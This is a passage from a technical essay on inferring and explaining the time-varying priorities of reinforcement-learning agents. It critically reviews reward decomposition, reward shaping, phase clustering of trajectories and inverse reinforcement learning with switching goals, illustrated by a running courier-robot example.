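where *y* holds the learned values, *F* holds the discounts, and β sets how strongly to penalise large rewards. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 at step 1 and another at step 8. Without noise or a penalty, the inversion recovers both exactly. With even a slight penalty, the later reward comes out smaller and spread over several steps. A reader of that chart would think that the agent expects less from the distant future than it does, and is vaguer about when. Tano and colleagues can correct the size, but only with extra predictions for different sizes of reward, and the blurring remains.

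They accept this because they want to model brains, where timing also gets less precise with distance. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) pursues a similar idea. In its example, an agent burns its mouth and then enjoys delicious coffee, but a single value hides that order. There is some biological evidence that brains use several discount factors. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum reflect different time horizons, and Samiei and colleagues cite 2025 work by Masset and others on dopamine neurons with different discount factors. None of this makes the inversion a good way to explain a trained network. If the timing matters, training a network to predict each step directly is much more reliable.

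Samiei and colleagues' agent mixes Q-values for ten discount factors, with weights that depend on the state. In one of their tasks, these weights were evidently not a reliable guide to how far ahead the agent needed to plan. The agent had to reach a large reward before it disappeared and then collect small ones. It learned to reach the large reward in every run, but in five runs it gave higher weights to discount factors that had performed poorly on their own.

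### The same choice with different timing

Even a perfect table depends on how the designer wrote the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add shaping rewards without changing which policies are best. Give every state a number Φ, called its potential, with zero for states where the episode has ended. Then add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from *s* to *s′*. Over an episode, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the discounts make them cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, and it is the same for every action.

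Suppose the courier's starting state has potential 0 and every later state of the trip has potential 20. The first step of the charger route then gains 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18. Steps 1 to 4 each gain 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, and the final step gains 0 − 20 = −20. The discounted sum of these extras is zero:

| Charger route | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
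| Original | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 29 | 13.03 |
| Shaping | 18 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −20 | 0 |
| Combined | 17 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 9 | 13.03 |

The direct route's extras also cancel, so both Q-values and the choice stay the same. But the chart now shows a large immediate reward and a smaller one at the end, instead of immediate penalties and a large reward at the end. If the chart is cut off after step 4, the charger route now totals 7.71 and the direct route 7.23, so the direct route looks slightly worse, whereas the same cut previously made it look much better.

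If a chart shows that the agent expects its reward early, that partly reflects how the designer assigned rewards to time steps. Charting events is safer, because the delivery happens at step 5 however the designer rewards it. If the chart has to show rewards, shaping should be a separate reward type, so that a reader can see it or leave it out.

### Looking forward, not back

All these methods start from an action and predict what will follow. Credit assignment instead starts from a reward that has already arrived and works out which earlier actions earned it. The courier's table shows the delivery reward at step 5 and nothing at the moment of charging. Credit assignment would give charging much of the 30 points, because charging guaranteed that the parcel arrived.

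In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) use credit assignment to train agents. A language model reads a run, names the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each outcome, and gives each event a weight. Their algorithm then moves the reward back to those events, and can repeat this for the events that led to them. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game, and gave all the reward at the end. On episodes of 1,000 steps, it worked about twice as well as the next best method.

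The procedure keeps the undiscounted total the same, which is a weaker guarantee than potential-based shaping gives. If it moved half of the courier's delivery reward from step 5 to a charging stop at step 2, the delivery value of the charger route would rise from 17.71 to 21.01, which could change the choice between two actions. For an agent trained this way, a table by future step would show when the algorithm awards credit, which may be long before anything useful happens.

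A forward-looking table doesn't assign credit either. In Breakout, the agent expects a reward about every 15 steps, and most of those rewards would probably arrive after any of several first moves. A tall bar at step 30 means the agent expects a reward then, whether or not the action contributes to it. Comparing the action's bars with those of an alternative shows what the action changes.

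## Cutting an episode into phases

A split by future step describes what the agent expects at one moment. Someone watching a whole episode may first want to know which moments belong together. On the courier robot's longer route, for example, steps 0 and 1 take it to the charger, it charges at step 2, and steps 3 to 5 take it to the customer. Phase methods look for stretches like these in recordings of a trained agent. Most of them follow the same procedure:

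1. Describe each recorded step with a list of numbers, such as the state, the action or the activations inside the network.
2. Put similar steps in the same cluster.
3. Make neighbouring steps likely to share a cluster, so that the labels don't flicker.
4. Choose the number of clusters.
5. Work out what the steps in each cluster have in common.

A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps in one cluster. The same cluster can come back later, as "charging" would for a robot that works all day.

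The description in step 1 strongly affects the clusters. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, describe an agent in a small maze that fetches a ball and returns to its starting point. The outward and return trips cross the same squares, so clustering by position mixes them up, although the agent is doing something different on each. The researchers separated them by mirroring the coordinates of every state after the agent reached the ball, which moved the return trip to its own part of the map.

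### Clustering a network's activations

Few tasks have such a convenient fix, so for Atari games Zahavy and colleagues used the network's internal representation of each state. They recorded 120,000 game states from agents that act on Q-values, and for each state they saved the 512 activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its Q-values. They used t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar items close together, to turn these activations into a two-dimensional map. They then clustered the states by their map coordinates and the agent's predicted value.

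Standard clustering algorithms assume that every data point is an independent sample. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016) points out, steps from an agent's run violate this assumption. Zahavy and colleagues therefore changed k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Their version compares the centre with a whole window of neighbouring steps:

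$$c(x_t)=\arg\min_i\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w}\lVert x_j-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the description of a step, *μᵢ* is the centre of cluster *i*, and *w* is the number of neighbours on each side. Expanding the squares shows that this is the same as averaging the window and assigning the average to the nearest centre. Averaging makes the labels steadier but can erase short phases. Suppose each of the courier's steps is described by one number, 1 while it charges and 0 otherwise, and the cluster centres are 0 and 1. With one neighbour on each side, the average at step 2 is 1/3, which is closer to 0, so the charging phase disappears.

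They tried between 15 and 25 clusters, because they found smaller models too simple and larger ones too cumbersome to analyse. They ranked the models by how compact the clusters were, how rarely the agent left a cluster, how predictable the next cluster was, and how well the clusters reproduced the agent's predicted values. They then picked the model that ranked near the top on all four measures.

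The value measure is a rough counterpart to checking that component values add up. It treats each cluster as a single state with an average reward *r*, an average length *k* and transition probabilities *P*, and solves

$$v=(I-\gamma^{k}P)^{-1}r$$

(The printed formula has a plus sign where the minus should be.) If the result differs a lot from the network's predictions, the clusters have merged states to which the network assigns different values.

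None of 10,000 random clusterings beat the chosen model on these measures. This is a weak test, because random clusterings ignore similarity, so almost any sensible clustering would beat them.

The Breakout clusters do look like phases in the everyday sense. The agent first carves a tunnel through the left side of the bricks. The carving spans three clusters, which differ in the ball's position and direction, and the agent doesn't leave them until the tunnel is finished. It then moves to clusters where it tries to keep the ball above the bricks, where it scores quickly and safely. A separate cluster holds states in which a bug lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel.

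Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether the clusters predict how well a game will go. They compared the agent's transitions between clusters in its best and worst games, then flagged new games once they began to resemble the worst ones. The unflagged games scored 36% above the overall average in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man, so the clusters predict performance to some extent. But the gain comes from leaving out bad games, and nobody took over the flagged ones to see whether a person would have done better.

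### Ten phases of a running stride

In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) looked for phases in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional robot with a front and a back leg. The agent observes 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and sets the force at six joints to run forward as fast as it can. The researchers recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps each from a well-trained policy.

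They clustered the states that the robot visited, not the network's activations. UMAP, an algorithm similar in purpose to t-SNE, placed the 5,000 states on a two-dimensional map. Hierarchical clustering then started with every state on its own and kept merging the two clusters whose merger added least to the spread within clusters. They did this for every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest transition entropy:

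$$H_c=-\sum_i\frac{N_i}{N}\sum_j\frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}\log\frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}$$

*N* is the total number of steps, $N_i$ is the number in cluster *i*, and $N_{ij}$ is the number of times a step in cluster *i* leads directly to one in cluster *j*. The entropy is zero if each cluster always leads to the same next cluster. It was lowest with ten clusters, which are called phases.

To describe each phase, they fitted a model that predicts each joint force as a sum of separate effects, one for each of the 17 inputs. The R² column below shows the fraction of the variation in the policy's actions that this model reproduces. The percentages are calculated from their transition counts.

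| Phase | What the robot does | Stays in the phase | Usual next phase | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airborne, legs extended | 18% | 1 (74%) | 0.76 |
| 1 | Lands on the front leg | 1% | 2 (98%) | 0.61 |
| 2 | Pulls in the rear leg | 3% | 3 (95%) | 0.70 |
| 3 | Pulls in the rear leg | under 1% | 4 (98%) | 0.65 |
| 4 | Leans back | 0% | 5 (87%) | 0.72 |
| 5 | Rises into the air | under 1% | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) | 0.90 |
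| 6 | Airborne, leaning further back | 0% | 7 (79%) | 0.68 |
| 7 | Lands on the rear leg or both | 0% | 8 (over 99%) | 0.68 |
| 8 | Rises | 7% | 9 (92%) | 0.85 |
| 9 | Rises | 15% | 0 (76%) | 0.82 |

The phases follow a regular order. With natural logarithms, the counts give an entropy of about 0.42, compared with 2.30 if all ten phases were equally likely to come next. The robot usually repeats phases 0 to 5, but about half the time it leaves phase 5 for a longer cycle through phases 6 to 9. Yasui and colleagues suggest that this happens when the robot fails to return directly to phase 0.

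However, the robot stays in the same phase on only 5% of steps, so the average phase lasts about 1.05 steps. These phases are positions within a stride, too brief to be periods in which the agent pursues one thing. Nothing in the clustering procedure encourages consecutive states to share a cluster, although the researchers describe it as doing so. Neither the map nor the merging uses time, and the entropy only affects the number of clusters.

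The additive models suggest which inputs matter when. In phase 0, for example, the robot's height has a strong effect on the joint forces, which would make sense for a robot that is about to land. The fit is worst in phase 1, where the model leaves 39% of the variation unexplained. The researchers attribute this to the sudden forces of landing and argue that the models only need to capture general tendencies. They don't compare the fit with that of a single additive model for the whole run, so it's unclear how much dividing the run into phases helps.

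### How many phases?

Low transition entropy is a poor guide to the number of phases, because long phases easily achieve it even when they are meaningless. If we cut any 1,000-step run in half and call each half a phase, almost every step leads to another in the same phase. The entropy is then about 0.007, far below the 0.42 for the running stride.

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato's follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), acknowledges this weakness and reports that the original method failed to find consistent phases in two other simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. The new version describes each step by its state and action together with the next state and action. It also replaces the entropy with a score called external concentration:

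$$C_{\text{ext}}=\sum_i w_i\,(1-P_{ii})\,\max_{j\neq i}P_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of steps in cluster *i* and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the next step is in cluster *j*. To avoid too many clusters, the method rescales both the score and the number of clusters to run from 0 to 1, then picks the number with the largest difference between them. With a search from 2 to 20, each extra cluster costs 1/18 of the range. A search from 2 to 40 would charge only 1/38, so the answer can depend on how far the researcher decides to look.

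The table gives averages over ten random seeds, with the original method first. Rotation measures how consistently moves between clusters circle the centre of the map in one direction, with a maximum of 1.

| Robot | Number of clusters | Rotation | External concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 → 10.3 | 0.371 → 0.670 | 0.174 → 0.462 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.0 → 7.7 | 0.614 → 0.756 | 0.775 → 0.846 |
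| Walker2D | 6.3 → 12.3 | 0.403 → 0.476 | 0.007 → 0.023 |

External concentration rises partly because the new method uses that score to choose the number of clusters. The rise in rotation is better evidence, at least for Ant, and it comes mostly from the richer description of each step. Ant reaches 0.645 with the new description and the old entropy criterion, but only 0.390 with the old description and the new criterion.

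The number of phases is also unstable. On Walker2D, the new method averages 12.3 phases, with a standard deviation of 5.3. On HalfCheetah, the original method averages 8.0, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the ten phases in the first study are one of several plausible counts.

A more serious problem for someone interested in an agent's priorities is that the new score penalises long phases. If a phase lasts ten steps on average and always leads to the same next phase, both factors in the formula are 0.1, so it contributes only 0.01 times its share of the steps. A one-step phase that always leads to the same next phase contributes its full share. The score would therefore penalise a cluster like "heading for the charger", in which a real courier might spend hundreds of steps. A better measure for this purpose would ignore the steps on which the agent stays in the same phase and score only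 how predictable the changes between phases are, with a separate choice of how long a phase should last.

### What the body contributes

Yasui and colleagues clustered the states of a legged body running fast and concluded that the policy internally acquires a phase structure. The clusters aren't enough to show this, because any controller that keeps a legged body running will produce a cycle of similar postures, whether or not it internally distinguishes landing from take-off.

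Researchers could test this by running the same analysis on other controllers for the same body, such as a fixed rhythm of joint forces that ignores the state, or a linear policy, which multiplies the 17 inputs by constants and adds them up. If these controllers produced the same phases in the same order, the body's physics would be enough to explain the finding. If the phases differed between controllers that ran equally well, they would depend on the controller, though they still might not exist as separate states inside it.

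Clustering activations, as Zahavy and colleagues did, examines the network more directly but also needs a comparison. Activations are calculated from the input, so a cycle of inputs will tend to produce a cycle of activations even in an untrained network. As a control, researchers could feed the same recorded states to a network with random weights and cluster its activations. Only structure beyond what appears in the random network would be evidence of learned phases, and researchers would still have to test the trained network to show that its actions depend on that structure.

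The same doubt applies to the fork after phase 5. Yasui and colleagues fitted one additive model to the steps that led to phase 0 and another to those that led to phase 6. The body's tipping speed had a stronger effect on the joint forces in the second model. They infer that the policy uses this speed to switch between the two cycles. But a body tipping faster might end up in phase 6 whatever the policy does. In a simulator, we could stop the run in phase 5, change only the tipping speed, and continue twice. The policy would respond to the new speed in one continuation, and the other would use the joint forces the policy would have produced at the original speed. If both lead to phase 6, the fork is due to the body's motion rather than the policy's response to it.

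### From codes to named behaviours

In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) aim for longer, more recognisable phases. They use recorded runs of partly trained agents, the kind of data from which a new policy can learn without acting in the environment.

A neural network reads up to 50 or 60 steps of states and actions and produces a vector at each step. It then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of standard vectors, called codes. A second network has to predict the following states from the codes, so each code has to capture what the agent is doing. The method draws a graph with one point per code and connects the codes with a weight:

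$$w_{ij}=\text{Count}(c_i\to c_j)+\lambda\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is how often code *j* directly follows code *i*, as a fraction. Spectral clustering then cuts the graph where the connections are weakest. A gap in the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix determines the number of groups.

Rishav and colleagues say that the second term groups behaviours with similar representations, but the printed formula gives more weight to dissimilar ones. For two pairs of codes that never follow each other, with squared distances of 0.1 and 4, the weights are 0.04 and 1.6 when λ is 0.4, their setting for the simplest task. The clustering would therefore most strongly favour keeping the dissimilar codes together. A term that shrinks with distance, such as $\lambda e^{-\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert^2}$, would give 0.36 and 0.007 and match the stated aim. The mistake may be only in the printed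 formula, which anyone reusing the method can check against the public code.

The researchers tested the method on HalfCheetah, Seaquest and a small grid with lava and two goals. It found ten behaviours in each of the first two and twelve in the grid. The researchers named each behaviour by looking at examples. Some names are informative, such as "crossing lava" in the grid and "filling oxygen" in Seaquest, but others are vague. Five of the twelve grid names refer to exploration, and two are "transition stage". The researchers attributed the many exploration clusters to the partly trained agents, which still explored a lot.

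In the grid, prediction error was nearly the same with 16, 32, 64 or 128 codes, but the larger lists left more codes unused, so they settled on 16. Those 16 codes became twelve behaviours, so at least eight behaviours consist of a single code, and the clustering merged very little. For the two harder tasks they used 128 codes. They tuned λ for each task to get clusters that people could interpret. This tuning is reasonable for a practical tool, but it means that interpretable clusters are no longer independent evidence that the method works.

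The last stage links a new policy's actions to these behaviours. The researchers train that policy on all the recorded data and train one imitator per behaviour on only the steps in that cluster. To explain an action, they compare it with what every imitator would do in the same state and pick the closest:

$$k^*=\arg\min_k\lVert a-\hat a_k\rVert^2$$

The policy's action is *a*, and $\hat a_k$ is the action the imitator for behaviour *k* would take. For games with a short list of actions, the method compares probabilities instead. The paper reports high accuracy but gives examples rather than a number, and it's hard to see what a number would measure, since nobody knows the right behaviour for an action in advance.

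The rule also returns an answer even when every imitator is far off, and some answers are nearly automatic. An imitator trained on "moving left" will mostly predict moves to the left, so it will match most of the policy's moves in that direction. Rishav and colleagues hope that attribution shows where the policy learned a decision. Similarity can't establish that, but removing the "moving left" stretches from the data, retraining the policy and checking whether the action changes would test it.

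### A behaviour is not an objective

"Moving left" describes what the agent does but not why. In Seaquest, a submarine might move left to shoot an enemy, to dodge one or to collect a diver.

An agent's states can cluster by a feature that the agent doesn't value, so clusters can mislead readers about its goals. Zahavy and colleagues' map of a Seaquest agent had separate clusters for states in which the agent was carrying a diver, and rescuing divers earns points in the game. But the agent's predicted value didn't rise when a diver was nearby or had been collected, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

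Component values can supply the missing reason. Compare the chosen action with an alternative at every step, as before, then average each reward type's difference over the phase. Suppose that in the morning the courier's customer is to the west and the charger to the east, and that on the last trip of the day it is the other way round. The robot heads west both times, and the distances and risks are as in the earlier examples:

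| Phase | Delivery | Battery | Movement | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading west, morning | +4.16 | 0 | +1.25 | +5.40 |
| Heading west, last trip | +2.41 | +4.86 | −1.47 | +5.80 |

Clustering by movement would give both trips the same label, even though the robot heads west for delivery in the morning and mainly for its battery on the last trip.

An average can hide a change of reason halfway through a phase, so it helps to plot the differences for individual steps as well. One could also cluster the differences themselves, which would put the phase boundaries where the reasons change, even if the robot kept moving in the same direction. Without the reward types, an observer can only try to infer a goal for each phase from the behaviour.

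### Agents that show their current objective

A designer can also build the agent so that its current objective is a readable variable. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level controller picks a goal, such as a location, and passes it to a lower-level controller, which picks the actions. Researchers have trained both levels with decomposed-reward Q-learning, so that each action comes with the current goal and a value for each reward component.

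They tried this on a navigation task in which the agent has to visit two places in either order and avoid an obstacle. The obstacle matters mainly when the agent drives to the left, so its component value is hard to interpret without knowing where the agent is heading. The explicit goal provides that information, though the evidence for this benefit is qualitative.

The design has drawbacks. Someone has to define the possible goals and write a separate reward function for the lower level. The goal also stays fixed until the lower-level controller finishes its attempt, so the agent can't switch goals partway through. And the lower level might learn to ignore the goal it receives. To check, we can put the agent in the same state with a different goal and see whether its actions change.

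*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf et al., 2018) describes an agent that switches between two complete policies. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, one policy maximises the score. The other learned from 100 demonstrations in which the player avoided eating ghosts, although ghosts are worth 200 points each. At every step, a third component, the orchestrator, chooses which policy acts, and anyone can see which one it chose.

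A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the demonstrated rule gets. At moderate settings, the orchestrator learned to use the rule-following policy while any ghost was "scared", and therefore edible, and the score-maximising policy the rest of the time. This pattern is easy to interpret partly because the designers gave the orchestrator only one piece of information about the game, the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The agent's overall behaviour changed abruptly as λ increased. It ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when λ was above 0.22.

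On its own, the score-maximising policy averaged 1,676 points, and the rule-following policy averaged 1,269 and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. An agent that eats no ghosts can't score more than 1,370, so obeying the rule means scoring at least 306 points below the first policy's average. That loss is due to the rule. To measure any points lost by making the agent readable, Noothigattu and colleagues would have had to compare the orchestrator with a single policy trained on both objectives. They discuss that alternative but don't report results for it.

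Knowing which policy is active also falls short of knowing which objective decided the action. The rule-following policy still gives some weight to eating dots and winning, and both policies will often choose the same move. In those cases the switch makes no difference, so an explanation should also show what the other policy would have done. The orchestrator's training signal has a familiar flaw as well:

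$$r_t=\lambda\left[r^{C}_t+\gamma V^{C}(s_{t+1})\right]+(1-\lambda)\left[r^{R}_t+\gamma V^{R}(s_{t+1})\right]$$

*C* marks the rewards and values of the rule-following policy, and *R* marks those of the score-maximising policy. Each value is the expected return if its own policy acts from then on, but the orchestrator can switch policies at the next step. The sum combines futures that can't both happen, as in the Hybrid Reward Architecture.

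A third design sets priorities during training only. Tao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Multi-Phase Multi-Objective Dexterous Manipulation with Adaptive Hierarchical Curriculum*, trained a robot arm to push a cube off a table quickly and without touching the obstacles around it. They divided the task into three phases by the position of the arm's tip: outside the obstacles, among them, and close to the cube. In each phase, the robot learned the objectives in order of priority, and an episode ended early if it did worse on one that it had already learned. They compared four ways to set the priorities, with 300 training episodes and 40 test attempts each:

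| Priorities | Successes | Obstacle contacts | Seconds to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for each phase by the algorithm | 37 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Set for each phase by the designers | 34 | 5 | 4.4 |
| One order for all phases | 30 | 36 | 6.5 |
| None, equally weighted sum | 4 | 39 | 8.3 |

Explicit priorities came with better performance here, although 40 attempts are too few to tell the first two rows apart. The equally weighted sum might also have done better with other weights or longer training.

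However, the priorities are a record of how the robot trained, and the finished policy is a single network that doesn't contain them. The ranking can also mislead, because the algorithm puts first whichever objective has the largest average reward in a phase, ignoring the sign. In the first phase, that objective was avoiding obstacles. Tao and colleagues explain that the arm can't touch an obstacle in that phase, so it earns the full reward for avoiding them at every step. The algorithm therefore gives top priority to the one objective that the arm's actions can't immediately affect.

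## Inferring changing priorities from behaviour alone

Sometimes an observer has neither the reward function nor the network, only recordings of the states an agent visited and the actions it took. The clustering methods of the last section can group such recordings into phases but don't give a phase a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would make sense of it. This requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. A common one is the Boltzmann rule, under which better actions are more likely:

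$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Under this rule, the charger route's lead of 5.80 means the courier robot takes it 99.7% of the time. An IRL algorithm tries a reward function, computes the action probabilities it implies, and adjusts the reward until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. The observer usually has to supply the discount factor, and often a model of how actions change the state.

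Classic IRL looks for a single, fixed reward function. This fits animals poorly, since a thirsty mouse stops being thirsty once it has drunk. Much of the work on changing rewards therefore comes from neuroscience. Several groups have used the same recordings, which Rosenberg and others published in 2021, of mice moving freely in the dark for seven hours through a labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds.

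### Goals that fade in and out

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at time *t* as a mixture of a few "goal maps":

$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad \alpha_{k,t}=\alpha_{k,t-1}+\epsilon_k,\quad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Each map $u_k$ assigns a fixed reward to every location. The weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ sets how much the map counts at time *t*, and it changes by a small random amount at each step. For 20-step trips through the labyrinth, two maps and their weights require 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every location and step would require 2,540.

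The fitting loop alternates between maps and weights:

1. Start with random maps and weights.
2. Calculate the action probabilities at every time step.
3. Keep the weights fixed and change the maps to make the recorded actions more probable, with a penalty for large map values.
4. Recalculate, keep the maps fixed and change the weights in the same way, with a penalty for sudden jumps.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the results settle.

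They first tested the method on 200 simulated runs in a 5×5 grid, where an agent's reward shifted gradually from a water location to a home location over 50 steps. The method recovered both maps and their weights accurately. However, it predicted held-out runs equally well with two maps and with three, so the researchers had to rely on already knowing the true number to choose two.

The method applies the same weights to every trip at a given time step, so the trips had to resemble each other. The researchers selected 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice and found a water map and a home map. Home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. In 207 trips by mice that were not short of water, the researchers found a home map and an "explore" map with rewards spread through the maze. In both groups, the method predicted held-out trips far better than two IRL methods with a fixed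 reward for each location. It needs more than a hundred trips because it may be impossible to tell from a single decision which map is active.

### Goals that switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that an animal pursues one of *K* separate rewards at a time and jumps between them. Each reward belongs to a hidden mode, and the chance of moving to another mode depends only on the current one. The fit uses expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between guessing the modes and fitting the rewards:

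1. With the current rewards, estimate the probability of each mode at every recorded step.
2. For each mode, draw steps according to those probabilities and fit a reward to them by ordinary IRL.
3. Update the probabilities of switching between modes.
4. Repeat.

Suppose two modes seem equally likely before a step, and the recorded action has probability 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The first mode's probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. The full calculation also uses the steps before and after. The second stage uses the Boltzmann rule to convert action frequencies into differences in Q-value. If the animal takes one action nine times as often as another, its Q-value must be higher by ln 9, or 2.2. These differences give a set of linear equations for the rewards.

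The method was tested on 1,024 simulated runs in which an agent heads for a far corner but may give up and return when it hits a barrier. With two rewards, the method predicted the agent's behaviour almost as well as the agent's true policy does, and it correctly estimated when the agent had given up. In the thirsty mice, it found a "thirsty" mode and a "tired" mode.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals change in jumps rather than smoothly, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. In the grid, their method beat that of Ashwood and colleagues even when both used only one reward. They attribute this to a better way of solving for the reward, so part of their advantage does not come from modelling switches. Their simulated agent also jumped between goals, while the one simulated by Ashwood and colleagues drifted, so each simulation shows that a method works when its own assumption is true.

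Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, make two additions to the model: the chance of switching can depend on the animal's location, and a mode's reward can depend on the previous location as well as the current one. The second addition suits a water port that gives nothing to a mouse that stays put. They simulated 200 runs of 500 steps in which the animal was rewarded only for arriving at the water port or leaving it. Every switching version predicted better than a single fixed reward, but only the version with both additions recovered the true rewards accurately.

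They then fitted 238 stretches of mouse behaviour, each 500 steps long, without first selecting similar trips. They chose three modes: water, home and explore. In explore mode, leaving the port was worth 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, arriving there 0.7 and staying there 0.4.

A second dataset, from mice in an empty arena, included dopamine measurements, which allowed a rare independent check on the inferred rewards. The correlations between inferred reward and dopamine in five modes were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Adding the previous state to the reward made predictions worse on this dataset, so the same form of model does not suit every recording.

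### How many goals?

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the switching probabilities with a small recurrent network that uses the run so far to give a probability for each mode. This allows a switch to depend on something that builds up, such as frustration. The table shows the method's average log-likelihood on held-out labyrinth data and, assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability it gave to the mouse's move.

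| Number of rewards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −0.871 | −0.760 | −0.646 | −0.587 | −0.546 | −0.521 |
| Typical probability | 42% | 47% | 52% | 56% | 58% | 59% |

Sheng and colleagues use three rewards, partly to compare their result with the −0.73 they report for Ke and colleagues' method. They say the gains level off from four rewards onward, although every extra reward still helps.

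These scores may be flawed. The network's input at each step includes the move the mouse is making at that step. If the score uses the network's output directly, the network can select the reward that favours that move. With four possible moves and four rewards that each favour one of them, it could score almost perfectly without finding any goal. The method of Ke and colleagues has to predict the move from earlier steps, so the two scores may not be comparable.

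Sheng and colleagues also ran a simulation with known rewards, in which an agent gives up more readily the more barriers it has met. These are the errors in the value of the recovered policies, where lower is better:

| Method | While heading for the goal | After giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

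According to the text, the new method had the lowest error for both goals, but the single reward had a lower error for the first. Adding a second reward mainly helped describe the behaviour that a single reward fitted badly.

Two research groups settled on two goals for the same thirsty mice, and two settled on three. They analysed different selections of trips, but they also used different rules for when to stop adding goals. Zhu and colleagues defend choosing the number of goals by hand because it lets researchers decide how finely to divide behaviour. That is sensible for describing a mouse, but it makes the number of priorities partly the researcher's decision.

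### New knowledge can look like a new goal

Behaviour can also change because the decision-maker has learned something. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) study how the allocation of livers for transplant has changed as medical knowledge has grown. They model doctors as facing a series of contextual bandits, choices where the best option depends on the case. They infer how the doctors' knowledge changed using two algorithms, only one of which assumes a fixed mathematical form for how behaviour evolves. They test both on real and simulated transplant data.

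Ashwood and colleagues suggest that their method could recover the changing goals behind such decisions. However, records of choices alone may not show whether doctors came to value different things or always wanted patients to survive and learned which patients benefit most.

The same doubt applies to another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which nine mice chose between two water spouts and the researchers sometimes switched which one gave water. The method found three modes, in which the mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time. The last, "exploration", occurred mainly just after a switch. But a mouse that wanted water throughout would also have reason to try the other spout after finding its usual one dry.

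### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited recordings and a reward that never changes, IRL can't identify the reward uniquely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. There are two kinds for an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule. One is potential-based shaping, which could give the courier 9 points for charging and take back the same discounted amount by the time it delivers. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The courier's low-battery trips therefore can't show whether its reward function deducts 20 points for a flat battery or 6 points for a particular stretch of road.

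More reward functions are consistent with the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action, because its choices show which option is better but not by how much. On the courier robot's low-battery trip, the charger route scores 3.39 higher than the direct one even with no delivery reward, because it avoids the battery penalty. An observer who saw only that choice could not conclude that the robot values deliveries.

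Skalse and colleagues also prove that recordings of an optimal agent barely constrain the reward in states the agent never visits. The main restriction is that rewards there can't be high enough to make leaving its usual path a better choice for the agent. If every recording comes from a low-battery day, the inferred reward for full-battery states could be almost anything. All these results assume that the observer has the right rule for how rewards lead to actions, and real decision-makers rarely follow such a rule exactly.

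The ambiguity is worse when the reward changes over time, because it can then arise at every time step, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. One remedy in that paper is to prefer the explanation with the fewest changes of reward.

### The courier's apparent charging goal

Suppose an observer has recordings of only the courier robot's position on its low-battery trips. The robot is in the same place at steps 2 and 3, but it charges at step 2 and leaves for the customer at step 3. A model with one fixed reward must give the same action probabilities at both steps, so at best it gives each action a probability of one half, and the pair a probability of one quarter.

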